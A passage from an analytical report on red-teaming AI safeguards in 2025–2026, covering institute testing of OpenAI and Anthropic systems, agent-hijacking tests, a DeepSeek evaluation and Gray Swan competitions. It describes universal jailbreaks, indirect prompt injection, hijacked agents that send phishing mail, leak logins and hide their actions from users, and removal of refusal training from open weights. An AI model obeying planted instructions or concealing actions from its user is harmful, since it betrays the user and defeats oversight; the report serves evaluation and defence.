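| FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities, each defeating some layers but not all |
| UK AISI | Prototypes, policy text and the monitor's reasoning, over four rounds | Seven universal attacks |

For each of the 16 cases above the threshold, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided after review that its policy allowed the content. It also patched all seven of UK AISI's attacks. When it published the system card, it had not yet given the institute the updated system to test, so only OpenAI had checked the fixes.

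UK AISI found complete attacks and FAR.AI did not. UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning, which probably helped a great deal, and OpenAI wrote that this made the institute's task easier than a malicious user's would be. But that access may not be the only reason the results differed. UK AISI ran its early rounds on o3, an older model, with an earlier set of safeguards. Its seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, which were not the product that customers received. Nobody published the hours UK AISI spent, so the two results can't be compared directly.

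CAISI also had early access for this work, and OpenAI supplied the biological questions that both institutes used. The system card lists no universal attacks found by CAISI and does not state whether CAISI searched for them for as long as the British team did.

### GPT-5 and the September accounts

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers the period from May through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It could switch off individual safeguards so that the institute could attack one component at a time. The teams met about once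 a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on the testers' findings.

UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports to OpenAI, which responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its rules, and retraining its classifiers. Some of the flaws were settings in which malicious content could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation, and OpenAI fixed these.

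The September count of "more than a dozen" reports covers a longer period than the system card's count of seven universal attacks, and it includes configuration errors as well as jailbreaks. The difference between the two counts is therefore not the number of universal jailbreaks that worked on GPT-5, which OpenAI does not give.

The company also reported that the institute considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack on the full system then took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. This is encouraging, because a real attacker would probably lose the account long before finishing. It also implies that the testers could still find universal attacks in the last weeks, though with advantages that a real attacker would lack.

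How reassuring the flags are depends on the bans that follow, which OpenAI had turned off for UK AISI so that its testing could continue. OpenAI tested its enforcement separately by passing two days of red-team traffic to its review team, which banned every active red-teamer. However, these testers had no particular reason to hide, and a determined attacker might spread the work over many accounts. OpenAI says it has measures against this, but it published no test of them.

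The protection was also narrow. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that at least three groups claimed to have broken GPT-5 within a day of its release on 7 August, getting instructions for explosive devices. Two of them needed no more than four messages. These claims and OpenAI's account can both be true, because the institute was attacking the defences against biological misuse. Davies, whose UK AISI team did the work, said that one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. Results for one kind of request, whether in a jailbreak headline or a good system card, may therefore be little evidence of how well a model's safeguards work on other kinds.

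### Anthropic's work with the institutes

The institutes had at least as much access at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received early versions of the company's classifiers, models with protection ranging from none to full, details of the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the exact requests its policy forbids. Testers could also see how the classifier's score changed with each attempt, so they could learn more from a failure than a customer, who learns only that the system blocked the request.

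The two institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found flaws both before and after release. Anthropic patched a set of flaws that let text planted in a conversation mislead the early classifiers. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching that attack alone would have left similar ones working. The testers found another universal jailbreak with an automated system they had built to improve a weak jailbreak step by step. Anthropic wrote that it was "using" this one to improve its safeguards, which does not necessarily mean it had fixed the problem.

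The company did not say how many vulnerabilities the testers found or how many hours they spent. It mentioned several universal jailbreaks, and the weakness the testers exploited in the older classifiers closely resembles the one that led Anthropic to adopt the exchange classifier. The paper on that classifier does not say whose findings prompted the change, but a connection is likely given the timing.

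The institutes' own posts add little. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that the public can't see, and refers readers to the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same, and credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". Neither institute published a count, so the figures of seven universal attacks and a dozen reports come only from OpenAI, although UK AISI welcomed the accounts and would presumably have objected to a serious error.

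The institutes were less open than in 2024, when they published compliance rates, sample sizes and how often human readers agreed with the grader. They had good reasons. A detailed report on a live system could help an attacker, and companies might give less access if they expected public embarrassment. But outsiders now learn about the deepest tests mainly from the company under test. Companies also still decide whether to give access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first letting UK AISI test it.

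### Hijacked agents

Agents create a problem separate from misuse by users, because an attacker can turn an agent against its own user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out. The American institute calls this agent hijacking.

The US AI Safety Institute published a test of agent hijacking in January 2025. The testers ran an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated settings in which agents do office work, banking and similar tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. The institute then developed new attacks with red-teamers from UK AISI, and the best of these succeeded in 81%.

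Both results came from the same model. The 11% measured its resistance to attacks already in circulation, and a company could have quoted that figure as evidence of a fairly safe product. When the institute made 25 attempts at each task instead of one, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. This matters because an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people needs only a few of them to work. As in the 2024 joint test, repeated attempts succeeded much less often on some tasks than on others.

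Six months later CAISI tested a commercial product, ChatGPT Agent, for hijacking. It had early access to the agent and kept attacking it after the release. OpenAI reported in September that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws. In certain circumstances, these would have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

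CAISI first thought the two software flaws were useless because of other protections in the product. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack on the model, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. The result depended on a team that knew both software security and AI models, because an ordinary software audit might have listed the flaws as harmless and a test of the model alone would not have found them. Public competitions on agents later collected far more attacks, but across many scenarios and with less time for each product.

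### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its models' weights for anyone to download. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three of them: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

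Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, twelve times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over the user's login details.

The gap between 94% and 8% is much too wide for grading errors to explain. But the test used a common technique, and developers train their models against common techniques. The hijacking test in January had already shown that a model can resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's systems that summer, so the 8% is not a good estimate of the chance that a skilled attacker would succeed against an American model.

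Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the comparison's results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His political use of the results doesn't cast doubt on the measurements, but it is a reason to ask why the centre compared these particular models. Of the American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight, and users could reach the others only through the companies' servers. Comparing open-weight models from both countries would separate the effect of a developer's care from the effect of releasing the weights.

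The jailbreak and hijacking rates also matter to different people. Someone who downloads a DeepSeek or gpt-oss model to do harm can remove its refusal training, so how often the model refuses as supplied hardly matters to them. A business that builds an agent on a DeepSeek model wants it to resist hijacking and has no wish to weaken it, so the twelvefold difference in hijacking rates is a practical reason to choose another model or add its own protections.

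### Why effort does not rise for open weights

The progress UK AISI saw at OpenAI came from the company's control over its own servers. OpenAI could put classifiers between the user and the model, count how often an account triggered them, close the account, and fix a flaw for every customer at once. Each patch to a hosted model forces attackers to search again, so *E*(*r*), the evasion time in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, rises sharply.

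None of this works once the weights are public and the attacker runs the model on a private computer, where nobody sees the failed attempts and there is no account to close. The attacker can remove the refusal training by training the model further on examples in which it complies. Only one person has to do this, because that person can share the altered copy, and *E*(*r*) is then close to zero for everyone else who uses it.

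Davies reported the same pattern from his team's tests. They had seen some progress on closed models, and "much, much less" where attackers could work on the weights directly. He did not give these results in hours of expert time. For an open-weight model, that measure would mean little if it covered only attacks through the chat window, since an attacker would change the model instead.

Before release, developers of open-weight models can still leave hazardous material out of the training data, which gives attackers less to uncover, or decide not to publish the weights of a model with too much hazardous knowledge. Both measures limit what the model can do for everyone, including legitimate researchers, whereas a classifier can be turned off for one customer and kept on for another. In August 2025 the AI Security Institute published a post on managing the risks of open-weight models, described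 in its summary as covering current methods and "open problems".

How much this matters for hosted models depends on how far open models lag behind them. The AI Security Institute's trends report cited outside estimates that the performance gap had narrowed to four to eight months. Those estimates are of general ability, and open models may lag further behind in the specialised knowledge needed to make weapons. But if the gap there is similar, a company that makes its best model very hard to jailbreak gains less than a year before an attacker can download a model about as capable and remove any safeguards it has.

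## Public red-teaming competitions, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's products in depth, but neither institute published a comparison of the two. Public competitions test more models in less depth. The organisers give the same participants the same tasks on a dozen or more models from rival companies, then publish the success rates. Gray Swan AI ran the two best-documented competitions, a large one on AI agents in spring 2025 and one on hijacked agents whose results appeared in March 2026.

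### How an arena works

Gray Swan says 631 people made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models in its first competition, held in September and October 2024. The company then opened the Arena, a website where it has held its competitions since.

A participant picks a model and a task, which the organisers call a behaviour, and tries to make the model do something its instructions forbid. One behaviour is to make an AI assistant in a medical office hand over another patient's records. The records and software tools are simulated, and each behaviour has a written standard for success.

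The organisers hide the models' names because participants might otherwise crowd onto a famous model or avoid one with a reputation for being hard. In spring 2025 they named each model after a star or constellation. In the later competition the site gave every participant a different set of invented names and listed the models alphabetically by those names, so the one that opened by default was effectively random.

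The prizes shape what participants do. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the rules page for the 2025 competition, lists $171,800 in rewards, including a $300 bonus for the first person to break all of a week's behaviours on one model and $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that the models refused. Half of the total went to the people who broke the most combinations of model and behaviour. Breaking the same combination twice earned no extra points, so a participant who had finished with a weak model had a reason to move on to a strong one. Consistent with this incentive, participants held about 119,000 chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the hardest models to break, and 57,000 with Llama 3.1 405B, one of the easiest.

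The rules also banned automated tools and barred participants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the competition ended. The results therefore describe people working by hand and mostly alone, whereas a real attacker can use software and look up what others have found.

Most of the judging was automatic. A program checked whether the agent had taken a forbidden action, and three language models voted on whether it had produced forbidden text. A participant who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at UK AISI. Appeals corrected only wrongly rejected attempts, since participants had no reason to appeal a win. Zou, Lin and colleagues found some undeserved wins when they read through a sample (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). In one task, the participant had to make the agent break a rule against writing in French, and satisfied the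 judges by getting it to repeat one word a hundred times. The published success counts are therefore probably somewhat too high.

For the later competition, the organisers also removed duplicates before counting. They compared digital fingerprints of the attack texts used on the same model and scenario, which catches identical copies but misses an attack with one word changed. This gap matters because the 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity, and some of them reused one template many times.

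### The agent competition of spring 2025

The competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also paid towards the prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as hiring staff, managing a calendar or selling medicines. They could attack directly by chatting with the agent or indirectly by planting text in something it would read.

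Many of the behaviours involved breaking a rule that the business using the agent had set. Some were no more harmful than a homework helper finishing a pupil's assignment. The competition therefore counted a broader range of behaviour as success than jailbreaks that extract help with a weapon. It did not test the defences that Anthropic and OpenAI were building against biological misuse.

Participants broke every model on every behaviour. The table shows selected results from Gray Swan (2025), with totals summed from its full list.

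| Model | Chats | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| o1 | 80,895 | 2,073 | 2.56% |
| GPT-4.5 | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 63,831 | 3,029 | 4.75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |
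| All 22 models | 1,797,957 | 62,137 | 3.46% |

Attacks succeeded about once every 15 chats against the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, and once every 68 against the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. Anthropic's models took the top three places. Sponsors could evidently keep their models anonymous. Seven models were unnamed at their developers' request, and none of the fifteen named models came from Google or Amazon, although both companies had models in the competition.

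OpenAI claimed in 2024 that reasoning before answering helps a model enforce safety policies. The competition roughly tested this claim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning switched on, but o3-mini did slightly worse at its higher reasoning setting. Zou and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

Attacks that had beaten the models that were harder to break, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, also worked widely when replayed against the other models. Models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. One attack template, with only the request changed, produced violations in 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Those rates go a long way towards a universal jailbreak but fall short of the 75% that FAR.AI requires.

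The researchers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including two that nobody had attacked during the competition. One attack per behaviour broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks per behaviour broke close to 100% for most models. All of these attacks had already succeeded at least once, so the result shows only how little work remains for someone who has a good collection. Nobody published the participants' hours for either competition, so the expert time needed to find the attacks is unknown.

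### Hijacking agents without the user noticing

The next competition dealt only with indirect prompt injection. Anthropic proposed it, and OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and both government institutes helped with the design or the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants spent three weeks attacking 13 models for a share of $40,000. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents using software tools, 15 involved agents writing code, and 8 involved agents operating a computer through its screen. The results by model leave out four scenarios from a trial run.

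An attack counted only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read so that its owner would miss a deadline, and gave the user no hint of this in its final reply. In most scenarios a program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion and passed it if every score exceeded 7. Requiring concealment makes sense because most users read only the final reply and would undo the damage if the agent mentioned it.

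Requiring the agent to hide the harmful action also lowers the success rates a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of chats and hid it in about 53% of those, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in about 24% of the cases where it took it, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of chats. The true rates of harmful action may be higher, because participants had little reason to submit chats in which the agent confessed.

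Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models, followed by the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. OpenAI's models also had low rates. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5%. Much of Gemini's rate came from scenarios where it operated a computer, in which 16.2% of attacks succeeded. Across all models, agents using tools were the easiest to hijack (4.8%) and coding agents the hardest (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents were harder to hijack because the coding scenarios, which were based on real transcripts, looked more like the examples developers use in safety training.

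Attacks that beat the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, transferred best to other models. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, the 44 that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had originally beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One participant's family of near-identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

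CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents this asymmetry as one of its main findings. This matters to anyone choosing a model, because an attacker who works out how to beat the most robust one can probably beat the others without further effort.

Successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. One would expect this because nobody repaired flaws during the competition, so an attack that worked in the first week still worked in the last. In the institutes' work with OpenAI that summer, engineers had repaired flaws between rounds.

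Unlike a stranger attacking by email, participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their classifiers and ran most models without reasoning, so the agents lacked protections that customers may get.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. That is fair with respect to the attackers' information, but a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI has since trained to attack other models. When the model wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, its average success rate was well above that of the human participants. OpenAI's researchers add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

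### How the denominator changes the result

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. A chat was any single try. A submission was a chat that the participant chose to send to the judges after seeing what the agent had done. The same successes therefore give two rates:

8,648 / 271,588 = 3.2% per chat

8,648 / 67,634 = 12.8% per submission

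Participants submitted only one chat in four, and they picked the promising ones. The success rate per submission therefore mostly reflects how well participants judged their own work and how strict the judges were. The success rate per chat, which the researchers report, is a better measure of the models. The 2023 DEF CON results showed the same gap between the two rates.

Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of chats, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The 0.5% rate therefore probably understates the risk for a business whose agent runs in one of those 13 scenarios and overstates it for one whose use resembles the other 24.

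The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attacks in the 2025 competition succeeded 12.7% of the time on average. The figure comes from a table by Zou and colleagues, but their totals of 62,000 successes and 1.8 million attempts give 3.5%. The table may count only submitted chats, in which case participants must have submitted about 489,000, or 27% of the total, which is close to the 25% of the later competition. Alternatively, the researchers may have averaged the rates for individual behaviours, which would give an easy behaviour with few chats as much weight as a hard one with many. The same table gives success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. Indirect attacks probably succeeded more often, but the size of the gap depends on how the researchers calculated the rates.

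Measured on the same denominator, the attack success rate against agents fell from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.2% in 2026. The 12.7% figure for 2025 uses a different denominator, so comparing it with the 3.2% would wrongly suggest that agents had become four times as hard to attack.

Both competitions also judged each attack on a single run, although a model may respond differently to the same attack. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the models they had beaten, many failed, although the success rate for the Claude and GPT models was at least 50%. Some of the 8,648 successes were therefore partly due to luck.

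### Capability and robustness

Earlier tests did not settle whether more capable models are harder to break. The competitions gave better evidence because they exposed many models to the same attacks. Zou and colleagues plotted the average success rate of replayed attacks on each model against the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The AI Security Institute published a version of this plot, using data from the same competition, and reported an R² of 0.097, a weak correlation.

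To calculate R², one draws the straight line that lies closest to the points and compares the scatter around the line with the scatter around the plain average:

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the line) / (squared distances from the average)

R² is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. A value of 0.097 means that a model's GPQA score accounts for about 10% of the variation in how often attacks on it succeed. Zou and colleagues report that more capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable.

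The R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31, but this estimate is very uncertain because there are so few models. If the plot includes all 19 models in the replay test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to +0.17. The data therefore rule out a tight relationship between capability and robustness, but not a fairly strong one or none at all. The true uncertainty is larger because several of the models share a developer and are not independent.

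Dziemian and colleagues found almost the same correlation in the later competition, −0.31 between GPQA scores and success rates across 13 models (*p* = 0.3, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about three times in ten). Agreement between two rounds with different models is somewhat better evidence than one round, but the interval for the two combined still just includes zero.

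A model's developer seems to matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini as on Kimi. GPT-4.5 is much larger and more capable than GPT-4o, yet participants in 2025 broke the two about equally often. Among Anthropic's models, however, the most capable was the most robust and the least capable was the least robust. That could be an effect of capability, or Anthropic may put more safety work into its flagship. In its December 2025 report, the institute also attributed most of the differences in safeguards to developers' effort.

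GPQA is a rough measure of capability here. A model could answer all of its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry and still be bad at distinguishing its user's instructions from those a stranger has planted in a web page. The best models' scores are also close together near the top of the scale. Reasoning before answering raises a model's score, and the later competition ran most models with reasoning off, so the plotted score may come from a more capable configuration than the one participants attacked. Errors like these tend to flatten the line, so a better measure of capability might show a stronger relationship.

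Zou and colleagues also plotted success rates against release dates and found little or no correlation. But most of the models came out within about a year of one another, which left little time for a trend to appear.

### Comparing one round with another

The rates per chat in the two competitions were similar, at 3.5% and 3.2%, but for the reasons shown in the table, they aren't evidence that a year of work on safeguards achieved almost nothing.

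| | Spring 2025 | Published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Kind of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Exchanges allowed | Several | One |
| What counted as success | The forbidden act or text | Usually the harmful act and a reply that hid it |
| Success per chat | 3.5% | 3.2% |

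Participants in 2025 succeeded more often with indirect attacks than with direct ones, so limiting the later round to indirect attacks should raise success rates, while requiring concealment should lower them. Nobody knows how the two effects balance, and none of the fifteen models named in 2025 was tested in the later round, so the two rounds have no common point of reference.

The attack success rate for Anthropic's best model fell from 1.47% in 2025 to 0.5% in the later round, apparently a threefold improvement. But the later model, Claude Opus 4.5, took the harmful action in about 2% of chats, so without the concealment rule its rate would have been no better than its predecessor's. That comparison isn't fair either, because the later model faced only indirect attacks. The competitions are good evidence that Anthropic's models were the hardest to break in both rounds, but they give only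 weak evidence of how much the models improved in between.

Gray Swan also changed its scoring in another of its 2025 challenges, where an attack had to succeed in several test cases rather than one, and participants could see the agents' instructions and reasoning. According to Gray Swan, about 7% of submissions passed. That is lower than the 12.8% in the hijacking competition, but an attack that works in several cases is harder to find.

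A fairer comparison keeps the attacks fixed and changes only the model. Dziemian and colleagues did this by rerunning their 2,679 collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks worked 16% of the time, against 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that gap exists because 344 of the attacks came from people who had been targeting Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 worked on that model again, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded about 37% of the time on it, compared with at most about 18% on Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model was clearly better at resisting these attacks.

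OpenAI reported a similar result for its own models, with GPT-Red's attacks succeeding up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. The same attacker wrote new attacks for each model, which is a harder test than replaying old ones, but OpenAI built both the attacker and the targets.

Replayed attacks become less useful as a test once developers train on them. Gray Swan gives each participating company only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while UK AISI and CAISI receive all of them. Each company therefore never sees some of the attacks, and those should remain a fair test of its models for longer.

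### Arenas later in 2026

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) announced that Gray Swan would repeat the hijacking competition every quarter, with new scenarios and current models. New scenarios keep companies from preparing for a known test, but they make each round harder to compare with the last. Including a few old models and some unpublished old scenarios in every round would solve much of this problem, though participants would spend time on models that few people still use.

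Between its prize competitions, Gray Swan runs *Proving Ground*, a standing arena with new challenges every Wednesday covering chat, images, agents and indirect injection. It mainly trains attackers and builds a public record of their skill, which suggests that participants in later competitions will be more skilled than those in earlier ones. If safeguards and attackers improve at the same pace, attack success rates will stay flat.

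In October 2026 Gray Swan announced a redesigned Arena, meant to attract people from all backgrounds, and a $300,000 challenge with several AI companies. The prize pool is its largest, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. A larger prize and less experienced participants would probably push the success rate in opposite directions, so the next rate will also be hard to compare with the earlier ones.

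Singapore held the second round of a multilingual red-teaming exercise focused on Asia and the Pacific in 2026, according to IMDA, the government agency that oversees media and technology there. In June a small public challenge on prompt injection ended with about 6,000 failed attempts. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought that developers' current training methods do make injection much harder. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate for that group of attackers below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But people in a public challenge tend to try the same ideas, so the failures are weaker evidence than 6,000 independent tests would be. Willison still advised against deploying an agent anywhere that a hijacking could do irreversible damage.

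## The UK report of a forty-fold rise in expert time, December 2025

On 18 December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The chapter on safeguards gives figures for how long experts needed to break them, which AISI had not included in its earlier published tests. News outlets reported one of those figures, a forty-fold difference between two systems, the same day.

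### A universal jailbreak in every system

The AI Security Institute's red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but the institute doesn't say how many systems the team attacked. It had studied more than 30 systems by then, but it tested some of them, such as o1, only for their capabilities. The institute explains in an appendix that developers sometimes gave it models before release, or with safeguards that differed from those on the public version, so some of the jailbreaks may have been easier or harder to use on the product that customers received.

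The finding shows that no developer had solved the problem by the end of 2025, but it doesn't show whether any had made progress, because a team that keeps working until it succeeds will report success against weak and strong systems alike. To measure progress, the institute looked at how much time its experts spent.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The forty-fold figure compares two leading systems, which the institute calls Model A and Model B, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The testers looked for a universal attack on each model that would get answers about biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily.

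| | Model A | Model B (released six months later) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Attack used | Publicly known | New and complex |
| Success rate of the attack | 98% | 89% |

The ratio of seven hours to ten minutes is 42, which the institute rounded to "~40x". Nearly all the uncertainty in this ratio comes from the ten-minute figure. If that time were really fifteen minutes, the ratio would be 28, and if it were five, 84. In both cases the increase in expert time would be close to seven hours.

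The added time matters more to an attacker than the forty-fold ratio. In the safety-case example, an attacker's 30 requests take ten days, and breaking Model A adds ten minutes. Breaking Model B adds about one working day if the attacker is as skilled as the institute's experts, which makes the whole project about a tenth longer.

A novice would need much more time, though the institute gives no measurement. If novices were fifty times slower (an invented figure), the seven hours would become 350, or about two months of full-time work, and many would give up. Most of Model B's protection against the people its developer worries about may come from the extra time novices need.

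### What the clock measured

The two times cover different kinds of work. For Model A, the tester found and applied a publicly known vulnerability, so the time excludes the work of whoever first developed the attack. For Model B, the testers had to develop a new attack. Davies said in his talk that the red team already knew about the public attack, so the Model A time probably also excludes part of the search for it.

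A like-for-like comparison would time experts attacking both systems without using anything already published. The institute hasn't released that time for Model A, but it would almost certainly exceed ten minutes, which would make the ratio lower than 40.

Real attackers can read the same public sources as the institute's staff, so ten minutes is still a fair estimate of the time needed to break Model A, and a developer who blocks every public attack deserves credit for it. But the ratio then depends on which attacks happen to be public. If somebody posted a working attack on Model B, the time needed to break it would fall from seven hours to minutes until its developer repaired the flaw, even though the safeguards had not changed. The institute attributes the progress to greater effort by companies to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly, safety training, such as OpenAI's method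 of teaching a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers, and extra monitoring, such as Anthropic's classifiers.

Several other things changed between the two tests, and most of them suggest that 40 is too low. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team responded with more sophisticated attacks. With the skills it had six months earlier, the team would probably have needed more than seven hours to break Model B. The institute describes the two attacks as performing similarly, but 11% of attempts failed on Model B compared with 2% on Model A, and closing that gap would have taken more work.

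The testers' access may also have affected the time they needed. The institute doesn't say whether it had the kind of inside information about Model B that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it in 2025. If it did, an expert with an ordinary customer account would need longer than seven hours. The public attack on Model A presumably didn't require inside information.

Chance is a further problem. The institute repeated most of its capability tests ten times per model, but an expert can't discover the same jailbreak ten times over, so each time in the comparison is presumably a single result. It is possible to work out how much a single result could mislead. Suppose that a system under attack has a constant chance of giving way in each minute. Let *R* be the true ratio between the average times for the two systems and *r* the ratio that one test of each happens to produce. Then

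P(*r*/*R* ≤ *x*) = *x* / (1 + *x*).

This probability is 2.5% when *x* is 1/39 and 97.5% when *x* is 39. With an observed ratio of 42, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio is 42/39 to 42 × 39, or about 1.1 to 1,600. The assumption exaggerates the role of luck, because experts work through their ideas in some order rather than at random. Even so, the calculation gives much better support for the claim that Model B was harder to break than for the claim that it was forty times harder.

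Davies anticipated much of this criticism. When he introduced the comparison, he called time a rough metric and said the institute was working on better ones. He still thought the change was real progress, and said he would have been very happy to hear of it six months earlier. He seems right about the progress, because a team that had broken one leading system with a known trick had to invent something new for another, and no plausible correction for the objections above removes that difference.

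The hours also depend on a person doing the searching. In February 2026 UK AISI reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program does the searching, expert time mostly measures how long it took to build the program, which its makers do once and can then reuse on every later target. The cost of running the program and the number of blocked attempts it leaves in a developer's logs are then better measures of how strong the safeguards are. Hours are still somewhat useful for measuring what an attacker without such a program would face.

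### From two systems to "model generations"

In the summary at the front of the Trends Report, UK AISI described a "40x difference in expert effort required to jailbreak two models released six months apart". It said the results were meant to illustrate broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers, and should not be read as a forecast. In a shorter summary, it followed the figure with the warning that "This progress is not universal".

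The UK government described the result more loosely in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It said the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had "increased from minutes to several hours between model generations", which was "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The institute has not said whether Model A and Model B came from the same developer, but this wording suggests that one developer's new model had replaced its old one, or that each new generation of models is much better defended than the last. If the two models came from different developers, the gap could reflect a difference between the companies that was already there when Model A came out.

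The press release said that every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, that protection varied across companies, and that the results came from controlled tests that did not assess real-world risk. But the forty-fold figure spread more widely than these caveats. Computer Weekly reported an increase "across multiple model generations", although the figure compared only one pair of systems. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) described a rise from minutes "in previous tests" to several hours, which wrongly implies that the institute had timed the whole field twice.

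Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the institute did not claim one. Extrapolating from them gives absurd predictions. A forty-fold rise every six months is a doubling roughly every five weeks, so Model B's counterpart six months later would have taken an expert 280 hours to break, and the one after that more than five years of full-time work. The government called the Trends Report a regular publication, but UK AISI listed no second edition among its posts up to late October 2026, so it has not extended the comparison to a third system in that series.

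The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published the same day, describes the report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation" and as evidence for policy decisions. It does not mention the forty-fold figure. The institute's other figures for expert time would have been more useful to policymakers because they show how much that time depends on the system and the question put to it.

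### Minutes for some requests and hours for others

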